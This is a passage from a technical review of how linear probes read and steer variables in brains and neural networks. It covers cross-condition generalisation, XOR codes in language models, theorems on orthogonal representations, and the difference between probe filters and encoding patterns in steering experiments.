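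Bernardi and colleagues found the same combination in a small artificial network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even, and whether it was above 4. Probes could read all 35 dichotomies of the digits from its last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two that the network had to report had a CCGP above chance.

When the monkeys made mistakes, CCGP for context fell significantly in all three areas, while ordinary decoding accuracy did not. This is weaker evidence for a special link between geometry and behaviour than it seems, because decoding accuracy may have fallen just as much. In dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, CCGP fell by 0.069 and decoding accuracy by 0.063, but the uncertainty for decoding was three times as large.

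### Geometry that differs between animals and changes with learning

Two animals can perform a task equally well and still differ in which variables a probe can decode from their brains in a condition it wasn't trained on. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* (Fascianelli, Battista and colleagues, 2024) analyses recordings from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex of two monkeys. One of four cues told the monkey either to repeat its previous choice or to switch. Each rule had two cues, a rectangle and a square.

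While the cue was visible, probes could read the rule from both monkeys' neural activity. In the first monkey, probes for the cue's shape transferred across conditions but the rule's CCGP was at chance, and the second monkey showed the reverse. This difference led the researchers to re-examine the animals' reaction times, which also differed in a way that matched the geometry. With only one monkey of each kind, the match could be a coincidence, but recurrent networks trained on the task showed a similar relation between geometry and reaction times.

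Transfer can also improve with learning while decoding accuracy stays the same. In *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, Wójcik, Stroud and colleagues (2026) recorded from two macaques, starting with their first session on a new task. The animals saw a colour and then a shape, and the XOR of the two predicted whether they would get a reward. Over about five weeks, shattering dimensionality fell and probes became worse at reading colour and shape separately, but they stayed just as good at reading the XOR.

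A probe for the XOR also began to transfer better across colours and shapes. Since the XOR determined the reward, the improvement could simply reflect the monkeys' expectation of reward or their preparation to drink. The researchers therefore introduced a second pair of colours that followed the same rules. They trained a probe to tell which rule the first pair of colours signalled and tested it on the second pair. They used only activity from before the shape appeared, when the monkeys couldn't yet know whether a reward was coming.

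Ordinary probes decoded the rule equally well early and late in learning. Probes trained on one colour pair and tested on the other performed slightly above chance at first, and about as well as ordinary probes by the end. The correlation between individual neurons' rule preferences in the old and new colours also rose, from −0.15 (not significant) to 0.37. Wójcik and colleagues moved the electrodes between sessions, so these results compare different samples of neurons and do not follow single cells through learning.

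Shattering dimensionality was high in Bernardi and colleagues' trained monkeys but fell with training in the animals studied by Wójcik and colleagues, who suggest that the difference comes from how the animals were trained. Their animals learned one task in which some features never mattered. In many other experiments, the same information is relevant at some times and irrelevant at others, which may encourage the brain to keep representing it.

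*Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference* (2024) compared four brain regions of neurosurgical patients who were learning a task that required inference. A probe trained on a task variable in one condition worked in another for several variables, but only in the hippocampus and only after the patients had learned to make the inference. The geometry of the hippocampal representations was similar whether patients learned by trial and error or from spoken instructions.

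### Partly overlapping maps in the human hippocampus

A probe can transfer even between codes that share little of their variance. In *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position*, Chericoni, Diao and colleagues (2026) recorded 726 hippocampal neurons in 21 epilepsy patients playing a video game. The players steered a dot to catch fleeing prey. When there were two prey, the researchers called the one the player eventually caught "chosen" and the other "unchosen".

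The researchers mapped how each neuron's activity depended on the position of each object. To compare two objects, they took the top ten principal components of one object's maps and measured how much variance these captured in the other object's maps, then divided this by the variance captured by the other object's own top ten components. This alignment index is 0 for orthogonal subspaces and 1 for fully aligned ones. It was 0.15 between the positions of the player and the chosen prey, and 0.12 between those of the player and the unchosen prey. In patients with eye tracking, it was 0.24 between the player's position and gaze.

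They then trained a probe to tell whether one object was on the left or right of the screen, and tested it on activity related to another object:

| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Player | Chosen prey | 0.73 |
| Player | Unchosen prey | 0.32 |
| Chosen prey | Unchosen prey | 0.26 |
| Gaze | Player | 0.79 |
| Gaze | Chosen prey | 0.62 |
| Gaze | Unchosen prey | 0.44 (not significant) |

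A probe can transfer well even when alignment is low, because it needs only one shared direction. Suppose two ten-dimensional subspaces share one direction that contains 15 per cent of the variance, and are otherwise perpendicular. Their alignment index is 0.15, but a probe for left and right can still transfer perfectly if it uses that direction.

The accuracy of 0.32 is significantly below chance, which indicates an inverted axis. Activity that means "left" for the player tends to mean "right" for the unchosen prey, so reversing every answer would raise the accuracy to 0.68. Chericoni and colleagues count this as generalisation. But a brain area that used the same readout for both would put the unchosen prey on the wrong side about two thirds of the time, unless it also had a signal for when to reverse the answer.

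Because players chase the chosen prey, the two are often on the same side of the screen. The researchers fitted the effects of all positions together to separate the effect of the player's position from that of the prey's. Any remaining correlation would make transfer between the player and the chosen prey look better than it is.

### The cost of a factored code

A factored code transfers well but can fail when it has to represent two objects at once. Suppose the activation for an offer is (value, position), where 1 means a high value or the right side and 0 means a low value or the left side, and the activations for two offers add up. A high offer on the left and a low one on the right give (1, 0) + (0, 1) = (1, 1). Swapping their sides gives (0, 0) + (1, 1), which is also (1, 1). The code contains both values and both positions but not which value belongs to which position, a limitation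 known as the binding problem.

Adding the XOR term as a third coordinate lets a linear probe distinguish the two pairs of offers, because this coordinate sums to 2δ for the first pair and to 0 for the second. A larger δ makes the pairs easier to distinguish, but it also brings the test points closer to the probe's boundary when a probe for value is trained on one side and tested on the other.

*Semi-orthogonal subspaces for value mediate a tradeoff between binding and generalization* (Johnston, Fine and colleagues, 2023) derives a general version of this trade-off. It describes a code as a rectangle, with value along one side and position along the other, plus a displacement of each corner out of the rectangle's plane. In this theory, how often a decoder assigns values to the wrong positions depends only on the size of these displacements relative to the noise. A decoder trained to read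 value at one position and tested at another makes fewer errors as the value side gets longer and more errors as the displacements grow. A code with intermediate displacements can keep both kinds of error low.

They tested the theory on 929 neurons from five reward-related brain areas in six macaques. The monkeys chose between two gambles, one on the left and one on the right. In all five areas, the direction that encoded value differed between left and right offers by more than noise could explain. The two directions were positively correlated in every area except the posterior cingulate cortex, where the correlation was not significantly above zero.

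A probe trained to tell high from low values on one side transferred to the other almost exactly as well as the theory predicted. The theory also predicted that binding would be better than chance in every area except the ventral striatum, whose code was closest to a plain rectangle. The researchers tested for binding errors only indirectly, by checking whether activity resembled the opposite arrangement of offers when a monkey chose the worse one. It did in two of the three areas with enough data, but one of those two had only two recording sessions.

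Johnston and colleagues found that while the monkey viewed the second offer, the direction encoding that offer's value was nearly orthogonal to the direction encoding the remembered value of the first. The same brain areas can therefore use a partly shared code for value across positions while keeping current and remembered values separate.

### XORs in language models

Language models also make XORs linearly readable, including some that they have no obvious reason to compute. One demonstration used Llama-2-13B (2023) and 3,000 statements such as "The city of Calgary is in Canada." Half of the statements contained "not", and half began with "Alice:" and the rest with "Bob:". Linear probes on the middle layers could read the name, the negation and the truth of the statement. They could also read the XOR of any two with nearly perfect accuracy on held-out statements. If "Alice" and "not" each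 count as 1, the XOR of name and negation is 1 for Alice's plain statements and Bob's negated ones, a distinction that seems useless for predicting text.

This finding seems to imply that probes transfer badly. Suppose a model represents a, b and their XOR equally strongly along perpendicular directions, which is the code above with δ = 1. If b never changes in the training data, a probe for a gives equal weight to a and to the XOR. When b changes, the two contributions cancel and accuracy falls to chance. This can happen even if b is uncorrelated with a and the researcher has never thought of b. Yet probes of language models often transfer reasonably well. For example, in Llama-2-13B, a truth probe trained on Alice's statements also worked on Bob's.

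A likely explanation is that the model represents most XORs more weakly than the variables themselves, which makes δ small. In Llama-2-13B, negation and name were visible in the first and third principal components, while their XOR appeared only from about the sixth onward. Many weak XORs together can still make transfer fail. Suppose K other variables stay constant in training and the model represents the XOR of each with *a* at strength δ. If all K change at test time, transfer fails once K·δ² reaches 1, which takes 100 variables when δ = 0.1. If only some of them change, the test points just move closer to the boundary, which fits the observation that probes tend to get gradually worse as the test data become less like the training data.

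The truth probe transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones. Here the XOR of truth and negation has a natural meaning. It indicates whether the city is in the named country, which would be useful for a model to represent strongly. This feature matches truth for plain statements and is the opposite of truth for negated ones.

It is less clear why a model would represent the XOR of name and negation at all. Several explanations are possible:

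- Random nonlinear processing could produce it by accident. Shuffling Llama-2-13B's weights left name and negation readable, but a probe for their XOR did no better than 75 per cent, the accuracy that a probe for "Alice or not" would reach. In small random networks, XORs became readable only when the input repeated each variable many times.
- The model could represent one variable slightly differently depending on the other, for instance because the same attention heads carry both. A consistent difference of this kind is enough for a probe to read the XOR, even if no part of the model computes it.
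- The model could compute other combinations that are useful. XOR(a, b) equals a + b − 2ab, where ab is 1 only if both variables are 1. A model that represents "first name Michael and last name Jordan" therefore makes the XOR of the two names readable as well.
- Early layers could compute many combinations in case later layers need them.

*Compressed Computation* supports the third explanation in a small network, where training on the AND of pairs of inputs also made their XORs readable. How common such XORs are in large models is uncertain. In a preliminary test on another language model, probes read the name and the sentiment of a product review with over 90 per cent accuracy, but read their XOR with at most 75 per cent, which again is no better than a probe would do by reading OR instead.

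Varying b in the training data removes the problem for b, because a and the XOR then no longer agree on every example. To protect a probe fully, a researcher would have to vary every variable whose XOR with a is strongly represented by the model, including variables that nobody has thought to label.

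## When successful readout does require orthogonal codes

A probe can classify perfectly, and even transfer to one new condition, when the variables' directions overlap. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a much stricter kind of success requires orthogonal directions. Their theorem covers variables with two values and probes trained by gradient descent on the logistic loss. If probes trained on many different subsets of the data all classify every combination of values correctly, and all assign the same probabilities, then the code is additive and its variables are orthogonal.

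### Three requirements

Suppose that k variables have n possible values each, which gives n^k combinations. A network with fixed weights has one activation for each combination. A researcher trains one linear probe per variable on some of the combinations, then repeats this with other training sets. Uselis and colleagues require three things of the probes:

- Divisibility: for every combination, some region of activation space exists that the probes jointly classify as that combination.
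- Transferability: whichever permitted training set the researcher uses, the probes classify all n^k combinations correctly.
- Stability: probes from any two permitted training sets assign the same probabilities to every input.

Transferability implies divisibility. It resembles a perfect cross-condition score (CCGP), but it must hold for each training set separately.

The theorem applies if the permitted training sets are either all sets of 2^(k−1) + 1 combinations, just over half of the total, or all sets made up of one combination and the k others that differ from it in a single variable. With ten binary variables, each training set contains 513 of the 1,024 combinations in the first case and 11 in the second.

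With two binary variables, both rules permit the same four training sets, each of which leaves out one combination. The table gives a maximum-margin size probe's readings on the disc left out of training, when the encoding directions for size and brightness have equal length. A positive reading means "large". Readings are scaled so that the training examples nearest the decision boundary read +1 and −1.

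| Disc left out of training | Directions 37° apart | 66° apart | 90° apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, dim | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Small, bright | +0.6 (wrong) | −0.2 | −1 |
| Large, dim | −0.6 (wrong) | +0.2 | +1 |
| Large, bright | +1 | +1 | +1 |

At 37 degrees, two of the four training sets produce a perfect probe and the other two produce one that fails. A researcher who left out the large, bright disc would not see the failure. At 66 degrees, all four probes are correct but differ in confidence, so the code satisfies transferability but not stability. Only the orthogonal code satisfies both.

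### How the proof works

When a linear probe can separate the training examples, gradient descent on the logistic loss turns the probe's weight vector towards the maximum-margin direction. This direction is parallel to the shortest line segment between the convex hulls of the two classes.

Some permitted training sets contain only one example of a class, say a single large disc. The maximum-margin boundary must then depend on that example, so the probe outputs exactly +1 for it. Every activation is the only example of its class in some permitted training set, and by stability, all permitted training sets give the same probe. This probe therefore outputs +1 for every large disc and −1 for every small one, whatever their other properties.

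The shortest line runs from the single large disc to some weighted average of small discs. Since the probes for the other variables also output exactly +1 or −1 everywhere, Uselis and colleagues show that this average contains only one disc, the one that differs from the large disc in size alone. Changing size therefore moves the activation by 2w/‖w‖², where w is the size probe's weight vector. This movement is the same for every combination of the other variables, so the code is additive.

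Orthogonality follows from the same readings. Changing brightness doesn't change the size probe's reading, so the brightness movement is perpendicular to the probe's direction, w. Since w is parallel to the size movement, the two movements are perpendicular. In such a code, each variable's probe direction is also its encoding direction.

Conversely, if an additive code has orthogonal differences, every permitted training set gives the same correct probe. This is because the shortest distance between the classes is the distance between two activations that differ only in the variable being read. There are 2^(k−1) such pairs, so any training set of 2^(k−1) + 1 examples contains at least one complete pair.

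### What the theorem assumes

The premise requires far more than one accurate probe. With three binary variables, the first rule already permits 56 training sets, and the probes from all 56 must agree. Because of the converse, a researcher can still learn something by retraining on a few subsets. If maximum-margin probes disagree by more than noise explains, the code is not both additive and orthogonal. Agreement among a few probes is weaker evidence that the code has both properties.

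The conclusion also depends on how the probes are trained. If least-squares regression replaces the logistic loss, the oblique code passes every test. Any three of its four activations determine the same linear function, which cancels brightness exactly. Without noise, the same is true of any additive code with linearly independent directions. Regression probes can therefore succeed after training on any permitted set even when the code is not orthogonal. The joint code still fails, because three of its activations contain no information about where the fourth lies.

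Stability has to be measured at a fixed scale. On separable data, gradient descent keeps lengthening the weight vector, which pushes the probability of each correct answer towards 1. After enough training, the probabilities would be almost identical in the 66-degree code too. The proof avoids this problem by rescaling every probe as in the table above.

Finally, the theorem is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns new probes on an existing network. Uselis and colleagues note that, in practice, a network is trained once on a single dataset. CLIP, for example, can classify pictures by comparing them with descriptions such as "a photo of a cat", which act as one set of probes. If these descriptions classify every combination correctly, CLIP has generalised in the ordinary sense without meeting the theorem's premise.

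### What accurate probes require on their own

Without stability, accurate probes constrain the network only weakly. Uselis and colleagues prove that if linear probes classify k variables correctly in all combinations, the activations need at least k dimensions.

The proof counts regions. Each binary probe divides the space with a flat boundary, and k boundaries in d dimensions create at most

C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d)

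regions. This is less than 2^k whenever d is less than k. For example, three lines divide a plane into at most seven regions, but three binary variables have eight combinations. For variables with more values, the same argument applies to any two values of each.

The bound does not depend on the number of values, because one dimension can hold many. If a variable takes the values 1 to n along a single coordinate x, and the probe for value j returns the score 2jx − j², the highest score comes from the probe whose j equals x. When x is 3, the scores for 2, 3 and 4 are 8, 9 and 8. The number of values does matter under a stricter requirement, that each probe return one fixed score whenever its value is present and another whenever it is absent. With k variables of n values each, the network then needs at least 1 + k(n − 1) dimensions. Five variables with ten values each would need at least 46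 dimensions instead of five.

The bound of k dimensions is compatible with superposition, because superposition relies on most variables being absent at any time, so most combinations never occur.

Perfect classification also does little to constrain how the activations are arranged, because an activation can move anywhere within its decision region without changing how any probe classifies it. Uselis and colleagues constructed codes from which linear probes classify two variables perfectly, even though a sum of one vector per variable explains as little as 32 per cent of the variance.

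### Additive fit in vision models

Uselis and colleagues then measured how closely existing vision models approach the additive, orthogonal ideal. They tested the CLIP and DINO families and SigLIP, which, like CLIP, learns from captioned pictures. Each of their three main datasets contains one picture for every combination of four to seven properties, such as shape, colour and position.

Each value of each property has a vector, which is the average activation for all pictures with that value minus the overall average. The additive fit is the R² from predicting each picture's activation as the sum of the vectors for its values. It is a version of reverse R² in which every value has its own yes-or-no variable.

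Before computing the fit, the researchers projected the activations onto the subspace that the probes' weight vectors span, to remove information unrelated to the chosen properties. They also rescaled every principal component to variance 1, because otherwise one dominant property can hide the failure to represent another. In one constructed example, the code did not contain the second property at all, yet the fit was 0.99 before rescaling; it fell to 0.56 afterward.

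| Measure | Pretrained models | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Additive fit | 0.4–0.6 | 0.12–0.42 |
| Similarity between directions of different properties | 0.09–0.12 | 0.32 |
| Similarity between directions of the same property | 0.53–0.55 | higher than between properties |

Similarity here is the average absolute cosine, so 0 means orthogonal. The ranges for additive fit overlap because they cover several datasets, but on each dataset every pretrained model had a better fit than the random one. Still, about half of the variance in the probes' subspace was not additive. This non-additive variance was spread over many components, with no sign of a few large interactions.

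A cosine of 0.1 corresponds to an angle of about 84 degrees, which is close to orthogonal. But random directions in 768 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of only about 0.03, so after training the properties still overlap more than random directions would.

These measures cannot rule out a joint code. In the joint disc code, the exact probes for size and brightness span a plane, and the four activations form a square when projected onto it. The projection removes the XOR, which accounts for a third of the original variance, so the additive fit is 1. The average directions for size and brightness are also orthogonal. To detect the XOR, a researcher would have to report the fit without the projection or test the probes on combinations held out of training.

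### What a correlation across models can show

Uselis and colleagues trained probes on 10 per cent of the combinations in each of three datasets and measured accuracy on unseen combinations. Models with a higher additive fit were more accurate on all three datasets. The relation persisted when they trained on anything from 0.1 to 99.9 per cent of the combinations, but it flattened where accuracy was already near its maximum.

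This supports using additive fit to predict which of several models will handle new combinations better, but it does not show that a more additive code causes the better performance. The models differ in size, training data and training objective, any of which could improve both measures. Several are also closely related, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent models would.

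The two measures also depend on the same probes, because the subspace used for the additive fit comes from the probes whose accuracy is being compared. When the researchers trained the probes on more combinations, the fit rose even though the model had not changed. Part of the correlation could therefore reflect how well the probes were trained.

The correlation also doesn't show that generalisation requires additive codes, because models with a fit of around 0.5 can classify most new combinations correctly. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which concerns perfect and stable transfer, but it limits what anyone can infer from ordinary accuracy.

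Another experiment suggests that the training objective alone can favour this geometry. Uselis and colleagues adjusted the activations and probes directly, without a network, using standard classification losses. They trained on all combinations, or on a sample of 100,000 when there were more. Additive fit was at least 0.7 in most settings, and the directions of different variables became more orthogonal as the number of variables grew. The training did not reward success on unseen combinations. To test for a causal effect, researchers could vary how strongly training encourages additive codes in otherwise identical networks and compare the networks' accuracy.

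### Learning many tasks at once

The small transformers that favoured factored codes had a single task, predicting the next token. Another possible explanation for such codes is that a network has to solve many tasks that depend on the same variables. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, tested this with five variables. One network scrambled the variables into sparse activity with an effective dimension of about 190. From this activity, a second network learned multiple yes-or-no tasks, each defined by a random flat boundary in the space of the five variables.

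The researchers then trained probes on one half of that space and tested them on the other. After training on a single task, the network's last hidden layer had collapsed to roughly one dimension. With eight tasks, classification accuracy in the held-out half exceeded 90 per cent. With nine, regression there reached an R² above 0.8, even though the network had been trained only to classify which side of a boundary each input was on.

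The dimension of the correct answers explains this. Every answer depends on a weighted sum of the same five variables, so the answers to P tasks vary mainly in P or five dimensions, whichever is smaller. The last hidden layer must supply all these answers through a linear readout, so training strengthens a component with that number of dimensions.

This depends on the tasks being nearly linear in the variables. When Johnston and Fusi divided the space into a grid and assigned each cell to a random category, the network did not recover the variables, but adding 45 such tasks to 15 linear ones made the code only moderately less additive. The result also depends on how well a linear probe can read the variables from the input. When the probe did poorly, the trained network's regression scores in the new half were low, and for the most tangled inputs they were at chance. Johnston and Fusi suggest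 that linear separability in the input may be a prerequisite.

The test results are evidence that learning many tasks produces approximately additive codes, but not that it makes the directions orthogonal. A regression probe trained on half of the space can transfer perfectly to the other half even when the code is oblique, because it learns to cancel the other variables.

### When orthogonal codes are optimal

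Wakhloo, Slatton and Chung (2026), in *Neural population geometry and optimal coding of tasks with shared latent structure*, derive a reason to prefer orthogonal directions. They consider a simple readout that adds up the training activations, counting those from one class as positive and those from the other as negative. With equally common classes, its weight vector is the difference between the class averages. Averaged over random linear tasks, its error rate is

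E = (1/π)·arctan √(π/(2p·c²·D) + 1/f + 1/s − 1),

where p is the number of training examples. The other four quantities describe the code:

- c measures how strongly individual neurons correlate with the variables.
- D is the effective dimension of the activity.
- f is highest when independent variables have orthogonal directions and equal variance.
- s is highest when noise stays out of those directions.

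More training examples shrink the first term under the square root, so c and D matter less. Errors due to f and s remain no matter how much training data there is. Suppose a noiseless code represents many independent variables in pairs. The two encoding directions in each pair have a cosine of 0.8, and different pairs are orthogonal. Then f is 1/1.64, and the error rate with unlimited data is 21 per cent, compared with zero if all the directions were orthogonal.

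A least-squares probe with unlimited data would make no errors on either code. Orthogonality matters so much for this readout because a difference of averages cannot cancel an overlapping variable. Wakhloo and colleagues report that, in all their analyses, the readout's errors correlated strongly with those of support vector classifiers, which are maximum-margin probes. Overlap can therefore still cause errors in better readouts when examples are limited or noisy.

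Wakhloo and colleagues prove that, in their model, the best code assigns uncorrelated variables to orthogonal directions. If the variables are correlated, it assigns their principal components to orthogonal directions. How the best code divides variance among these directions depends on the amount of training data. If one variable varies ten times as much as another, the best code gives the first nearly ten times the variance of the second when examples are scarce, but gives both almost the same variance when examples are plentiful.

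The derivation assumes that variables and activity follow a joint Gaussian distribution, and that all directions in the space of the variables are equally likely to define a task. The error formula still worked well when these assumptions did not hold. For a network trained to locate 12 points on a mouse's body in photographs, the formula's predictions were slightly biased but explained 99 per cent of the variation in measured error.

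Predicting the error of a given code is easier than showing that brains or networks reach the optimal one. Wakhloo and colleagues analysed recordings from eight rats learning a maze over eight sessions. In both the hippocampus and the prefrontal cortex, f rose steadily, as the theory predicts for an improving code. During the first four sessions, however, the effective dimension fell and the neurons' correlation with position and velocity rose, contrary to the theory. Both trends then reversed. The researchers attribute the early mismatch to a code that was still far from optimal, which is plausible, but only the later sessions agree with the full prediction.

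### The architectural argument

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer an explanation that does not depend on the tasks. Parts of a transformer communicate through linear maps. For example, the final layer computes the score of each possible next token as a weighted sum of activations. Saurez and colleagues argue that any feature read through such a map must occupy the same subspace in every context.

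Their proof assumes that some fixed weight vector w reads the feature correctly in all contexts. Any two contexts with the same value of the feature then give the same reading w·h, so their representations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. This follows immediately from the assumption and adds little to it. The probe direction is fixed, but the encoding direction can still change with the context, as it does in the two-context code described earlier, which a fixed probe reads exactly. The theorem also concerns one feature at a time, so it doesn't constrain the angle between two features.

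Saurez and colleagues provide some direct evidence for shared directions. They compared Llama-3-8B's activation for a word such as "France" with its activations for descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". Across four sets of categories, in 86 to 98 per cent of attention heads, the activation for a category's name was more similar to activations for descriptions of that category than to those for descriptions of others. Names and descriptions therefore share some structure, but the similarity could come from a small common component.

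They also trained a two-layer transformer to divide numbers modulo 97, and replaced its linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The nonlinear output was about 95 per cent accurate, while a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 per cent. In some runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded too. A nonlinear output therefore allows codes that a linear probe cannot read. A linear output layer can solve the task only if the answer is linearly decodable from its input. This requirement does not constrain other variables in the same activations or the angles between their directions.

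## Why the direction that reads a variable may not be the one that changes it

In the orthogonal codes of the previous section, each variable's probe direction is also its encoding direction, so one vector can both read the variable and change it. When encoding directions overlap, the probe and encoding directions differ. Many researchers still steer networks with probe weights by adding a multiple of the weight vector to the activation and expecting the variable to change.

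### Filters and patterns

Neuroscientists met this problem when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, distinguish a filter from an activation pattern. A filter is the weight vector of a linear readout, which combines measurements to recover a signal. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each measurement, so it estimates the encoding direction. A surgeon who used the filter to decide where to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question.

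Their simplest example has two measurement channels. The first records a brain signal plus the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the heartbeat, x₂ = d. The filter (1, −1) recovers the signal exactly. The second channel contains none of the signal, but its weight is as large in magnitude as the first channel's because it subtracts the heartbeat. The signal's pattern is (1, 0). This example has the same structure as the oblique disc code, with the heartbeat in place of brightness.

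A channel that only helps cancel noise can even get a larger weight than the channel that carries the signal. In another example, two classes differ only in the average of the first channel, and the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. Its output has a 0.92 correlation with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first channel alone and 0.04 for the second alone.

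Haufe and colleagues give a formula that converts a filter into a pattern. For one probe with weights w, the pattern is

p = Σw/(wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The numerator is the covariance of each coordinate with the probe's output, and the denominator is the variance of that output. Each entry of p is therefore the average change in one coordinate when the output rises by 1.

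In the earlier code h = a·u + b·v, with u = (1, 0), v = (0.8, 0.6) and therefore cosθ = 0.8, the exact probe for a is w = (1, −1.33). If a and b are independent with variance 1 and there is no noise, Σ has rows (1.64, 0.48) and (0.48, 0.36). Then Σw = (1, 0) and wᵀΣw = 1, so the conversion returns u.

This result holds only when the variables are uncorrelated. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5, the formula returns u + 0.5v, or (1.4, 0.3), because b tends to rise when a does. Converting the probes for a and b together corrects this. If W is the matrix whose columns are the probes, and S is the covariance matrix of their outputs, then the patterns are the columns of ΣWS⁻¹, which are exactly u and v here. But a researcher can include only variables that someone has labelled in this correction.

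Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues point out in *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) that for a yes-or-no variable, the pattern computed from the labels is the difference between the two classes' average activations. Many steering methods use this mean difference. The filter and the pattern point the same way for every probe only if the covariance is isotropic, meaning that the activations vary equally in every direction. For a single probe, it is enough for w to lie along a principal component, because Σw is then a multiple of w.

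Pahde and colleagues compared the two kinds of vector with known encoding directions in image classifiers. They added timestamps to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands, and changed the parts of computer-drawn birds. They had each picture with and without the change, so they could measure how it moved the activation. In all 13 convolutional layers of the network VGG16, and for all three sets of pictures, the mean difference was closer to this true direction than the classifier's weights were. The weights were better at separating the two classes.

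### Steering the two-direction code

The difference matters when a researcher adds one of these vectors to an activation. In the code above, the exact probe for b is (0, 1.67). Adding u raises the reading of a by 1 and leaves the reading of b unchanged.

Moving along the probe direction for a also changes b. Adding 0.36·w, which is (0.36, −0.48), raises the reading of a by 1. This vector equals u − 0.8v, so it also lowers b by 0.8. It is the shortest vector that raises the reading of a by 1, with a length of 0.6 compared with 1 for u. It is shorter because part of the increase in the reading comes from the weights that cancel b.

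So far, the exact probes have served as the measure of what changed. The later layers may read the activation differently. Suppose that one unit reads b by taking the dot product of the activation with v itself, and another reads a with u:

| Added vector | Exact probe for a | Exact probe for b | Unit reading a along u | Unit reading b along v |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | +1 | 0 | +1 | +0.8 |
| u − 0.8v | +1 | −0.8 | +0.36 | 0 |

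For the unit that reads b along v, adding the probe direction changes a alone, whereas adding u also changes the unit's reading of b. The direction that changes a alone therefore depends on how the later layers read b.

A researcher who wants to imitate a change in the input should still use the encoding direction, u. Because the code is additive, adding u produces exactly the activation of an input in which a is 1 higher and b is the same. The unit that reads along v outputs 0.8a + b, so adding u raises its output by 0.8, just as a real increase of 1 in a would.

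The same confusion can distort tests of what a network's output depends on. A common test computes the dot product of a concept's vector with the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Suppose the output is b, read with the exact probe (0, 1.67). The dot product with u is 0, correctly, because the output doesn't depend on a. Using the probe weights for a instead gives −2.2, which wrongly suggests that raising a lowers the output.

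Experiments on language models also suggest that the effect of steering depends on the later layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) applied each model's output layer directly to activations from earlier layers and measured how often the highest-scoring word was the right answer. Across 24 pairs of answer classes, the highest accuracy at any layer predicted how strongly the mean difference could steer the model, with rank correlations between 0.86 and 0.91 in five models. Continents were easy to read this way and easy to steer, while it was hard to read or steer whether a number is odd or even.

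In layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a small nonlinear network could recover the answers to five kinds of question more than 70 per cent of the time, but the output layer could read none of them and steering had no effect. Depth accounts for part of the relation between readability and steering, since both improve in later layers, but a correlation of 0.51 remained after Billa controlled for it. Billa attributes the failures in the middle layers to nonlinear encoding. However, the test uses only one fixed linear readout, so the failures could equally come from a linear code that the output layer doesn't read directly.

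### Probing and steering at the same side effect

A larger push usually has a larger effect, so comparing a probe with the mean difference requires a fair measure of strength. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) compared a family of directions at the same level of side effects, for truthfulness and sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

Let Δμ be the difference between the average activations of the two classes, and let Σ_W be the covariance of the activations within the classes. Each direction in the family is

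w_λ ∝ (Σ_W + λI)⁻¹Δμ,

scaled to length 1. At small λ, this is close to a discriminant, which adjusts the mean difference to cancel variation within the classes. At large λ, it approaches the mean difference.

In the two-direction code, if a separates the classes and b varies within them with variance 1, then w_λ points along u − 0.8v/(1 + λ). As λ approaches 0, this approaches the probe direction, which cancels b completely. When λ is 1, it cancels half of b's contribution, and as λ grows very large, it approaches u. Sadeghi and Becker measure λ in units of τ, the average within-class variance per dimension.

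To measure the side effect, they steered the model on 200 unrelated Wikipedia sentences and computed the average KL divergence between its next-word predictions with and without steering. They then compared the directions, setting the strength of each to produce the same small divergence. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood gap between the true answer and the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the odds of positive words, such as "great", after a prompt that began a restaurant or shop review and ended with "Overall, the experience was".

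Probing worked best near λ = τ, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on held-out texts. At the mean difference, AUROC fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. In all six combinations of model and concept, steering worked best with λ between 10τ and 316τ, closer to the mean difference.

The results depended on the concept. For truthfulness, the best probe steered only 21 to 64 per cent as strongly as the mean difference, and no direction in the family was clearly better than the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe steered 99 to 111 per cent as strongly as the mean difference. A direction between that probe and the mean difference, chosen on one half of the held-out reviews, steered 27 to 56 per cent more strongly than the mean difference on the other half.

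The sentiment result depended largely on the texts. The probe had read the first 120 words of each review, while the steering prompt contained only the first 24 words and the added phrase. Sadeghi and Becker repeated the experiment with matched texts for probing and steering. The table gives the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect:

| Concept | Model | Best AUROC, original texts | Steering, original texts | Steering, matched texts |
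|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | 0.960 | 21% | 29% |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | 0.961 | 25% | 19% |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.968 | 64% | 130% |
| Sentiment | Llama | 0.981 | 76% | 22% |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 0.966 | 79% | 34% |
| Sentiment | Gemma | 0.978 | 100% | 54% |

With matched texts, the advantage of an intermediate direction for sentiment disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank in Qwen. The 130 per cent figure for truthfulness in Gemma mostly reflects the weaker effect of the mean difference, which fell to a third when the researchers removed an instruction from the prompt. Even in that case, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was.

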